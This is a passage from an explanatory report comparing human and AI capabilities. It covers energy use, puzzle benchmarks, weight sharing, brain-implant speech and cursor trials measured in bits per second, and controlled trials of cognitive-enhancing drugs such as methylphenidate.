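Most of that price covers chips, buildings and profit, and nobody has published the electricity used, but a rough calculation is enough to show that the human brain used less. If there were 100 games, the human energy for all of them would cost about 7 cents. Even if electricity made up only 1% of Astra's bill, the model would have used about 2,800 times as much energy as a brain. With fewer games, the gap would be larger. More reasoning didn't always raise the cost, however. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with its reasoning turned off and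 $26,098 at the highest setting, where it also scored much better.

A machine can use thousands of times more energy than a person on an unfamiliar puzzle, but less on an ordinary writing task. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write a decent page in that time, and the rest of the body, which keeps the brain alive, uses energy too.

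Google's figure leaves out training. To include it, divide the training energy among all the tasks that the model ever performs:

$$E_{\text{task}} = E_{\text{run}} + \frac{E_{\text{training}}}{N}$$

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment, or 4.2 × 10^23 in total. V100 chips running at full speed would use about 350,000 kilowatt-hours to do this. Chips rarely reach full speed, so the true figure was probably several times higher. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, a hundredth of the full-speed figure.

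Each person has to be educated separately, whereas GPT-3 was trained once for all its users. The 350,000 kilowatt-hours used to train it come to 0.35 watt-hours per answer if spread over a billion answers, or 0.0035 watt-hours if spread over 100 billion. Newer models take far more energy to train, but the most popular ones also answer far more questions.

Chips use much of their energy to move numbers. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading the weights of a brain-sized network from memory three centimetres away would take almost 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would require almost 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each weight at the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer values. Data centres use each reading of the weights for many customers at once, which is partly why a single request can use so little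 energy.

### Where machines lead and where they fail

Some of the clearest AI results beyond ordinary human ability are in mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network of points and links stays connected when any single link is removed, there is a set of loops in it such that every link lies on exactly two of them. If the proof is correct, the model did something that mathematicians had been trying to do since the 1970s. Yet the same model, tested in the official harness, did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games that members of the public can solve in a few minutes.

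Machines can also do a very large amount of work at once. In a demonstration that Anthropic described to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one engineer had the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 copies of itself or similar agents for eight days, and the result ran on a laptop. If 1,000 of them worked throughout, they did about 22 years of continuous work. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the prototype would need much more work before people could rely on it.

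Other results are much weaker. On a test of business tasks, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the previous version's 27.6%. Handling objects is easy for most people and has been hard for machines, which fits Moravec's observation.

Models still state falsehoods as facts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on one test of factual recall was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

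Poor judgement may be a bigger weakness in AI systems than bad memory. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. Teams of experts used it on difficult research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the assessment found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model greatly overrated the originality of minor variations on existing work. It could save an expert weeks of reading and calculation without being a good guide to which ideas were worth pursuing.

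### Copying and sharing what a machine learns

Several of AI systems' advantages come from the way they store knowledge. A trained network is a list of numbers that an engineer can copy exactly onto any suitable computer. A student surgeon needs years of lectures and practice because nobody can copy a skilled surgeon's synapses into the student's brain.

Copies can also learn together. A network learns by adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces its errors. If *n* copies study different material and copy *i* calculates an adjustment *g*ᵢ, all of them can apply the average:

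$$\Delta w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

When copies of an AI model share adjustments to their weights, each copy benefits from everything the others studied. This works because the weights are the same in every copy, so an adjustment that one copy calculates also works in the rest. It wouldn't work between two brains, because their synapses don't correspond one to one.

People have to share knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration, and by one well-known estimate their behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, passing on the 10^12 bits in GPT-3's weights would take more than 3,000 years, while a computer network can do it in minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, since a good teacher doesn't need to transmit every detail of what they know, but it explains how thousands of copies of a model can pool their experience in a way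 that thousands of people can't.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes this as a trade-off between digital and "mortal" computation. Digital hardware uses extra energy to make every chip behave identically, so the same weights work on all of them and survive when a chip fails. A mortal computer would learn to use the quirks of its own parts. It could be cheap to build and run on very little power, but its knowledge would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. Brains are mortal in this sense, so if Hinton is right, some of their energy efficiency comes from giving up the ability to copy their knowledge. A designer with plenty of electricity might reasonably choose digital hardware instead.

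Engineers can also add memory, chips and power to a machine after they have built it. A skull allows no such expansion.

Digital networks can use better learning procedures too. The most important is backpropagation, which starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards through its connections to calculate how much each weight contributed. A neuron sends spikes down its axon in one direction and has no obvious way to receive such exact information back. Sandberg notes that researchers have proposed many approximations that living cells might use, and that brains may well use one. Machines can do the calculation directly, on hardware built for it. They can also perform some operations on whole tables of weights at once that no group of neurons could perform using only local signals.

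Machines' extra precision is a real advantage, but it hasn't yet made them better than people at learning from each example. It may help most when there is a huge amount of data.

### Whether neural networks show that brain circuits are efficient

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the success of artificial neural networks is strong evidence that the brain is well designed. He reasons that evolution and engineering are very different processes, so when both arrive at similar solutions, those solutions are probably good. Networks that learn from natural images develop detectors in their first layers like those in the primary visual cortex. Some also develop two separate processing streams, as the visual system does, when their connections have brain-like restrictions.

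Cannell makes a similar argument about hardware. Much of the brain's work amounts to multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. An efficient analog circuit for this has input wires running one way and output wires crossing them, with a weight at each crossing. He describes a three-dimensional version of this design and finds much the same arrangement in the cerebellum.

The visual evidence is fairly persuasive for early vision, but artificial networks and brains aren't independent designs. Engineers based the networks on neurons, and the closest similarities appear when they also impose brain-like restrictions. The resemblance is also incomplete. Carlsmith points out that networks sometimes group together images that no person would put in the same category, so they must be using different features than people do.

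A circuit can also do a calculation very well when the task doesn't need that calculation. Sandberg's sorting example illustrates how large the excess can be. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 comparisons. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs 3.6 × 10^18 during the hour a person needs, or 360 trillion for each comparison. Most of these operations support seeing, moving and paying attention, which the sorting itself doesn't require.

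Cannell limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, so the disagreement is about whether reasoning resembles those tasks. If scientific thinking depends on the same rich, parallel processing as vision, the brain's circuits may be hard to improve on. If much of it is handling symbols, people may be doing it very indirectly. Astra's shorthand for the puzzle games suggests that some reasoning about space and movement can also be reduced to a few symbols, although the model used an enormous network to produce them.

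Cannell also argues that the brain recognises things in nearly the fewest possible steps, so no AI system could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware. Even if he is right, this wouldn't help people keep up with AI, because an artificial brain with enough power could run much faster than a living one.

A superhuman result, such as a machine proving a theorem that people couldn't, shows that the brain isn't the best possible design for that task if energy and training data are unlimited, but not that living cells could do better on 20 watts. Even within one test, the ranking can reverse depending on which resource is limited. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player, but almost certainly more energy.

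A machine's failures are weaker evidence, because engineers can keep changing the design. Before ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, it predicted that people would still need fewer actions than machines, even after machines learned to solve the games. Astra proved this wrong in September.

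## Implant trials: what brain-computer interfaces add

AI systems can share what they learn by exchanging billions of numbers, while people have to talk, type or point. A brain-computer interface might remove that disadvantage by connecting a brain directly to a computer. Surgeons have now implanted these devices in enough people to show how fast they work. Nearly all of these people were paralysed or losing their speech, so the trials mainly measure how much ordinary ability an implant can restore. Whether an implant could give a healthy person something extra depends on how those results compare with what people can already do with their hands and voices.

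### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around it. A thin electrode about a tenth of a millimetre away can detect the change. The implant's electronics amplify the signal, filter out slower changes, and count a spike each time the voltage crosses a set threshold. One electrode often picks up several neurons, and many systems don't try to tell them apart. If the software adds up the spikes on each electrode every 20 milliseconds, 256 electrodes produce 12,800 spike counts a second.

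A program called a decoder turns these numbers into an action. A simple cursor decoder multiplies each electrode's spike count by a weight and adds up the results to get the cursor's speed in each direction. To find the weights, researchers show the person a moving target and ask them to imagine following it. Since the researchers know where the person is trying to go, they can choose the weights that best predict the intended movement from the spike counts. This process, called calibration, doesn't last, because electrodes shift slightly, scar tissue forms and cells change how they fire. Engineers call this drift, and it means the person has to calibrate the decoder again.

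Speech decoders rely on the same steps. One of the best documented is at the University of California, Davis. It has 256 electrodes on four small arrays in the left precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that coordinates speech, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. As the user tries to speak, software identifies the speech sounds, or phonemes, he is attempting, assembles them into words, and reads the words aloud in a synthetic copy of his old voice.

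The signals rarely identify a sound with certainty, so speech decoders also take account of which sentences are likely. If *s* is the recorded signal, the decoder looks for the sentence *w* with the highest value of

$$P(s \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the signal, and the second is the probability of the sentence according to a language model. Suppose a man tries to say "a glass of water", and the signal for the last word fits "waiter" twice as well as "water". If "water" is a thousand times more likely after "a glass of", the combined odds are 500 to 1 in favor of "water", so the decoder chooses it. This corrects many errors, but a person has to produce a clearer signal to say something unusual.

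All of these devices read attempts to move, such as an attempt to shape a word with the tongue and lips, rather than thoughts in general. Writing to the brain is a separate problem. The device passes current through its electrodes to make nearby neurons fire, and a device that reads well may be unable to do this.

### Speech implants since 2021

According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, the first decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words. Two much faster systems followed in 2023. At Stanford, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, communicated at 62 words per minute (Wu Tsai Neuro, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). In San Francisco, Edward Chang's team enabled a woman paralysed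 by a stroke to speak through an animated face at 78 words per minute.

Both systems got about one word in four wrong. If errors are independent, an eight-word sentence has only a 10% chance of being entirely correct at that rate, compared with 82% at an error rate of 2.5%. A slower system can therefore be much more useful if it makes far fewer errors.

The Davis team had reached that lower rate by 2024 with Casey Harrell, a man in his forties with ALS. *A Lost Voice Regained* reports that his decoder was 90.2% accurate after two hours of training data and 97.5% accurate by the final session, at an average of 31.6 words a minute. He kept using it at home, and in June 2026 the team published results covering two years. In that time he communicated more than 183,000 sentences, or close to 2 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to UC Davis Health (2026). At that speed,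 2 million words take about 600 hours, or 50 minutes a day for two years.

In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct, which is probably a better guide to daily life, where nobody chooses the sentences in advance. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* adds that he could also correct mistakes by controlling a cursor. His speech had become unintelligible, and he has now returned to full-time work as an environmental advocate, though this is a result from only one person.

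Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, began with cursor control. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* describes a man named Smith who types by imagining movements and has a computer speak the text in a clone of his old voice. According to Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*, a post on a shop's blog, the company's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a second person received one for speech in January 2026.

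According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Neuralink reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in their first week. That would be a much quicker start than Harrell's. But this is a company's account of one person over a few days, and the test conditions could easily explain part of the difference. The speech trial began in October 2025 and doesn't have to report results until October 2029, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*.

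In China, Youkun Qian and colleagues reported in 2025 that a participant with 256 electrodes on the surface of the brain could produce Mandarin at about 50 characters a minute. The decoder identified about 71% of single syllables correctly. Mandarin is a harder test in one way, because a change of tone can change the word. Fifty characters are very roughly equal to 30 to 35 English words, so the system's speed was closer to that of the 2024 Davis system than to Neuralink's.

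### How fast people act without an implant

Words a minute is a poor measure for comparing speech with cursor control, or either of them with thinking. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, convert many kinds of human activity into a common unit, bits per second. For each activity, they estimate how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, counting only differences that matter to the task. Choosing one of *n* equally likely outcomes in *t* seconds gives a rate of

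$$R = \frac{\log_2 n}{t}$$

The first example is typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same.

Other tasks separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9. Zheng and Meister also consider Twenty Questions,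 in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually succeeds, the thinker chose among about a million possibilities in a few seconds, or no more than about 10 bits a second.

The senses collect far more information than people act on. One cone cell, which detects light in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the eye's 6 million or so cones could together transmit 1.6 billion. Using a round figure of 1 billion and dividing it by the 10 bits a second of human behavior gives a ratio of 100 million, which Zheng and Meister consider largely unexplained.

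The ratio depends heavily on where one measures the incoming information. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 100 million bits a second or less. *The restless brain* says that only about a million leave the eye and about 10,000 reach the part of the visual cortex that receives them. By that last figure, the brain discards 999 of every 1,000 bits, rather than all but one of every 100 million. This disagreement matters little for an implant that sends out a person's decisions, because its speed depends on the 10 bits a second going out, not on the billion coming in.

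### Disputes over the 10 bits

Meister points out in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that perception measured separately is about as slow as movement. This is his answer to the objection that people could simply have slow fingers. The cubers are good evidence for his point, because they spend nearly as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be strange if their hands were holding back a much faster mind.

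A more serious objection is that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including these signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on the unconscious part. Paradromics makes implants with high data rates, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

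$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits per second}$$

This assumes that every joint can jump to any position at any moment, regardless of its previous position or what the other joints are doing. If each joint can only stay still or move one position either way, with equal probability, the total falls to about 220. It would fall further if the calculation accounted for joints moving together, as they do in walking. The true figure could still be well above 10, so designers of implants that restore natural movement have reason to want more data. But people don't consciously choose each of these positions, and controlling an ankle more precisely wouldn't help anyone keep up with AI at mathematics.

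Paradromics accepts that Zheng and Meister's findings seem to undermine the idea that implants would free a fast mind from a slow body. The company suggests trying to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking. The body can make all three movements at once, but the mind can't keep up.

The information rate isn't constant either. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. They excluded movements that people could predict and counted only the corrections people made after the target did something unexpected. The rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits a second and was highest when the target was hardest to predict. Lam and Zénon suggest that people process more information when the extra effort improves their performance. If so, 10 bits a second would be typical of a demanding task rather than the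 brain's constant speed.

The estimates in Zheng and Meister's own table also range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Much of the variation comes from how much each calculation allows for predictability. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for speech measured at the level of sounds, but about 13 at the level of words. A range of 5 to 50 would describe the evidence better than a single figure of 10, although even 50 is extremely slow for a computer.

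These methods measure only information that affects what a person does, so they would miss a much faster stream of thoughts that never reached the hands or the voice. Many people feel that they have such a stream. Zheng and Meister think this is an illusion: a person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes that freedom for thinking all of them at once. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious and treats the size of any hidden stream as something still to be measured. Twenty Questions is some evidence against a fast one, since the thinker in that game has nothing to do except think.

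### Implants compared with hands and voices

Speech implants can be compared on the same scale, again counting one bit per character. At five characters a word, 75 words a minute is 6.25 bits a second, and ordinary speech at 150 words a minute is 12.5. Counting the space after each word as a sixth character raises these figures to 7.5 and 15. The table uses five characters throughout.

| Speaker or writer | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
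|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford implant, 2023 | 128 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| San Francisco implant, 2023 | 253 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Davis implant, 2024 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Davis implant at home, 2026 | 256 | 56 | Under 1% in tests | 4.7 |
| Neuralink implant, 2026 | 1,024 | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | None | 120 | Not counted | 10 |
| Narrator of a lesson | None | 160 | Not counted | 13 |

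The implant figures are somewhat too high because they count wrong words as correct. Even by those figures, the fastest user conveys information about half as fast as a narrator. That is an enormous improvement for a person who can't speak, but a healthy person who used an implant instead of speaking would communicate more slowly and need brain surgery.

Progress since 2023 has been mostly in accuracy. The San Francisco system was already slightly faster than Neuralink's, but made more than four times as many errors. Harrell can also now use his implant for work without researchers present, and Neuralink says its system can detect when a person starts trying to speak, so the user doesn't have to press a button.

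Neuralink claims to have surpassed ordinary human performance at one task, moving a cursor. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that participants have used the company's implants for more than 50,000 hours, and that the company trained a general decoder on the recordings. The decoder converts noisy, unstable spikes into a steadier description of what the person is trying to do. Decoders built on it can work for weeks instead of days, and some users now need ten minutes of calibration a week rather than ten minutes a day. If independent researchers confirm these results, they are valuable progress against drift in the neural signals.

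The company also reports a record of 11.32 bits a second and says that most people without a movement disorder score lower. Researchers often score this kind of test by asking the user to select one highlighted square after another from a grid. With *N* squares, and *C* correct and *W* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the rate is

$$B = \log_2(N-1)\times\frac{C-W}{t}$$

On a grid of 900 squares, a user would have to make about 69 correct selections a minute, with no mistakes, to reach 11.32 bits a second. A score can change with the size of the grid, the user's practice and how much the software helps. Neuralink has also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the place the user seems to want, saving the time needed to cross the screen.

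The claim is hard to check against tests of computer mice. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with a device worn outside the skull. Neuralink's record is about twice the mouse figure, but pointing tests often calculate bits from a target's distance and width, which gives different numbers from the grid formula. A fair comparison would give people with and without implants the same grid, the same software and similar practice.

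Even if the record is real and beats most mouse users, it is almost exactly the speed that Zheng and Meister predicted for a brain connected directly to a computer. They wrote that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

A person can get much more done per bit by giving instructions to an AI system. Neuralink has connected its implant to Grok, an AI agent that can operate a computer. A man with ALS can silently give Grok a task in a few words, and it carries out the steps. A ten-word command might contain 50 bits and start an hour of work. That makes the man much more capable, but the extra capability comes from Grok, and anyone who can speak or type can use an agent in the same way. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that paralysed people who can still talk could control a robot with a few spoken words and avoid surgery.

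### Electrodes and the brain behind them

Jiang separates three things that people often call bandwidth: how many signals an implant records, how much a decoder can learn from them, and how much the person means to communicate. Engineers can greatly increase the number of recorded signals without much increasing the amount the person means to communicate.

Adding electrodes can produce little new information, even before it reaches the user. If all the electrodes detect the same intention, such as the direction to move a cursor, and each has its own random noise, doubling their number adds at most half a bit to each reading. The same limit applies to extra synapses between two cells. Going from 256 electrodes to 1,024 therefore adds at most one bit, and going from 1,024 to a million adds at most about five. New electrodes add much more if they detect something different, such as signals for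 the tongue when the existing ones cover only the lips. Once an implant covers the muscles used in speech well, though, these gains also start to shrink.

Harrell went from 31.6 to 56 words a minute with the same 256 electrodes, so the gain must have come from software, practice or both. The speed of speech implants still seems to be limited mainly by the technology and the effects of disease, because healthy people can talk nearly three times as fast as he does. Better devices might close that gap, but going much faster than normal speech would require the person to decide what to say faster than people normally do.

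An implant could monitor brain activity for information that people don't usually express. Jiang lists attention, emotion, fatigue, preparation for movement and the brain's response to errors as possible signals. A decoder that detected the user's reaction to a wrong word could correct it automatically, and one that predicted the next word could save time. But a word can be active in the brain without being what the person wants to say. It might be a word they are reading silently or a reply they have decided not to give.

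The user therefore has to approve the decoder's output, and approval is a slow human decision. If a computer offers eight sentences and the user picks one, the choice conveys at most three bits, however long the sentences are. Skipping approval would be faster, but the computer's guesses would then be presented as the person's own words.

The brain may also be slow because its timing evolved to suit the body. Jiang describes research by György Buzsáki and others showing that brain rhythms run at similar speeds in mammals whose brain volumes differ several thousandfold. Buzsáki has suggested that this is because the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within similar periods. If he is right, bypassing the body wouldn't automatically make the brain faster. But the similar rhythms could have other causes.

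A mind could also do more by pursuing several lines of thought at once. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits a second each would make the puzzle smaller, and that nobody knows why people can't have them. Even chess grandmasters consider one line of moves at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal, which is only ever in one place, through its surroundings. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks neural engineering may never overcome this limit. Nobody has tested his prediction by trying to give a person a second line of thought, but nothing in the trials so far contradicts it.

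### Restoring sight, touch and memory

Writing to the brain already works well for hearing. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on around 20 electrodes in the inner ear, and about a million people have received one. Users have to learn to interpret the pulses, which at first can sound nothing like speech.

Vision has been much harder. Zheng and Meister describe decades of attempts to stimulate the surviving cells of damaged retinas. All the patients remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business, leaving people with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Zheng and Meister argue that a computer could describe the scene aloud instead, since a person uses only a few bits of it. Paradromics replies that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon isn't the same as seeing it. Paradromics seems right about restoring a lost sense, because people value sight for more than the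 decisions it helps them make.

Results have also improved since that argument began. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported on 38 older people with macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina. Each received PRIMA, a chip two millimetres wide, implanted under the retina, that works with a camera on glasses. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. Their artificial sight is still far worse than normal sight.

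Implants can also restore some touch. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues tested one paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. When other electrodes gave him sensations of touch from the robotic hand, his median time to grasp and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The improvement came from restoring feedback that healthy people already have.

Memory stimulation comes closer to enhancement. Researchers usually study it in people with epilepsy whose doctors have already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues reported testing 25 such patients on word lists. Their system stimulated the temporal lobe, on the side of the brain, whenever its recordings suggested that the patient would fail to learn a word. This raised the chance of recalling a word later by about 15%, so a patient who would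 have remembered four words from a list would remember about 4.6.

Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a larger effect, also in 2018. They recorded the pattern of activity in each patient's hippocampus, which helps form new memories, when the patient remembered an image correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with a pattern based on those recordings, and memory performance improved by about 35%. But the group was small, and stimulation without such a careful pattern can do harm. In 2016, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus or the region next to it made memory worse in 49 patients.

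Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so stimulation may be correcting a fault that healthy people don't have. The tests also measured only memory for words and images, over minutes or a few days at most. Nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning. Implant trials enrol patients because the risks of brain surgery are hard to justify in anyone else, so good evidence about healthy people could take a long time to arrive.

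### Sending data in and installing knowledge

Enthusiasts sometimes hope that a future implant could load a language or a profession into the brain. The brain seems to have enough storage space for this. Zheng and Meister estimate that its synapses could hold up to 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 50 terabytes. A person who learned at 10 bits a second, day and night for a century, would acquire only about 3 × 10^10 bits, less than 4 gigabytes. Cannell's figure for the sensory information that a person might store over a lifetime is tens of thousands of times higher, at 10^15 bits. The lower figure leaves out anything people learn without noticing. On either estimate, most of the difficulty is in getting useful information into the right form.

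Sending signals into the brain faster doesn't speed up understanding. A student can already see a page of a proof in a fraction of a second, but understanding it takes an hour because the student has to connect each step to things they already know. If an implant delivered the same page straight to the visual cortex, the student would still need that hour to understand it.

Installing knowledge directly would mean making the same changes to the brain that studying makes. Because two people's synapses don't correspond one to one, someone would have to work out a different set of changes for each recipient. Suppose learning a profession alters just one synapse in a million, or 10^8 of them. In an implant with 1,024 electrodes, each electrode would have to set about 100,000 synapses individually, but a pulse of current affects many nearby cells at once.

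Scientists also aren't certain where the brain keeps long-term memories. Most think the strengths of synapses store them, but *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews several reasons for doubt. Most of the spines that hold synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, though memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook's proposal that the machinery for reading genes stores memories inside the cell is speculative. If something like it is true, a device that could set every synapse would still miss part of what a person knows.

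Researchers have created simple artificial memories in animals. They can activate the right cells to make a mouse fear a place where nothing bad ever happened to it. This links a place and a fear, both of which the mouse's brain already represents. A new idea in mathematics would need representations that the brain doesn't yet have.

Jiang uses the piano to illustrate a further difficulty with copying physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on the size of the hands, the strength of the fingers, the feel of the keys and years of correcting small errors. Even a perfect copy of the activity in the pianist's cortex would produce the wrong movements in someone with different hands. Jiang thinks stimulation could still speed up learning, though not replace practice, by giving better feedback or making the brain more ready to change while the learner practises.

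## Controlled trials in people: drugs, stimulation, training and AI help

Surgeons rarely put implants in healthy brains, but researchers can give healthy volunteers a pill, a weak electric current through the scalp, or a few weeks of practice. Many randomised trials have tested whether these treatments help people think better, and the average gains are small. Working with an AI system usually helps a person much more, but the two together often do worse than the system alone.

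### Why a control group matters

Suppose a student takes a memory test, swallows a pill and does better on a second test. The pill may have worked, but she may also have improved because she expected to or because the first test gave her practice. A randomised trial separates these explanations by giving some people, chosen by chance, a placebo instead. Both groups get the same practice and, if nobody can tell the pills apart, have the same expectations.

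Trials of mental training have a further problem, because people get better at whatever they practise. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* distinguishes near transfer (improvement on tasks similar to the trained one) from far transfer (improvement on different tasks). The review finds little or no reliable evidence for far transfer. Someone who practises memorising digits might learn to group them into dates, which helps only with digits.

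To compare trials that use different tests, researchers divide the gain by the spread of scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with treatment} - \text{average with placebo}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Hedges' *g* is the same measure with a small correction for sample size. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so an effect of 0.2 equals 3 IQ points. This conversion only illustrates the size of an effect, because few of these trials gave a full IQ test, and remembering a few more words doesn't make someone more intelligent in general.

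### Modafinil and methylphenidate

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness, and methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some students and office workers take them to try to think better. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep.

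Modafinil had an average effect of 0.12, equivalent to 1.8 IQ points. Methylphenidate had an average effect of 0.21, or 3.2 points, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Its largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, a separate meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.10 for modafinil and concluded that the drug has little potential except in sleep-deprived people.

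Even these averages may be too high. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 of 63 otherwise suitable papers because they couldn't get the necessary figures. If researchers report their results less fully when a drug has no effect, the missing papers would have lowered the averages.

A gain on a laboratory test also may not help with real work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, asked 75 students to study four short texts for 35 minutes and take an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The placebo group averaged 37.8 points out of 72, compared with 39.4 for the group that took the drug before studying and 40.9 for the group that took it before the exam. None of the differences was statistically significant.

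The title claims more than the trial can support. The 3.1-point gain from taking the drug before the exam is about 0.35 standard deviations, larger than the average effect in the meta-analysis. With groups of about 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of roughly 2 points to a gain of 8, which rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. A trial would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations.

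### The knapsack experiment

Most tests in these meta-analyses are simple, such as pressing a button when a light appears or repeating a list. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) wanted a test closer to the difficulty of everyday planning, so in *Not so smart?* they used the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and a person has to pick the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit.

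The obvious "greedy" method, which is to keep adding whichever item has the most value for its weight, can miss the best combination. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are one of 6 kilograms worth $9 and two of 5 kilograms worth $7 each. The greedy method selects the $9 item first, which leaves no room for another, but the two $7 items together are worth $14. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations, too many for a person to check one at a time. The researchers graded each puzzle from 0 to 4 by how many items a person had to choose correctly before the greedy method would choose the rest correctly.

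Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. Everyone took all four, in an order that varied between groups so that practice wouldn't favour any one drug. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, they began eight puzzles of 10 or 12 items, with two attempts of up to four minutes at each.

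People worked harder after taking the drugs. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds to each attempt and dextroamphetamine about 19. On either drug, participants also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant.

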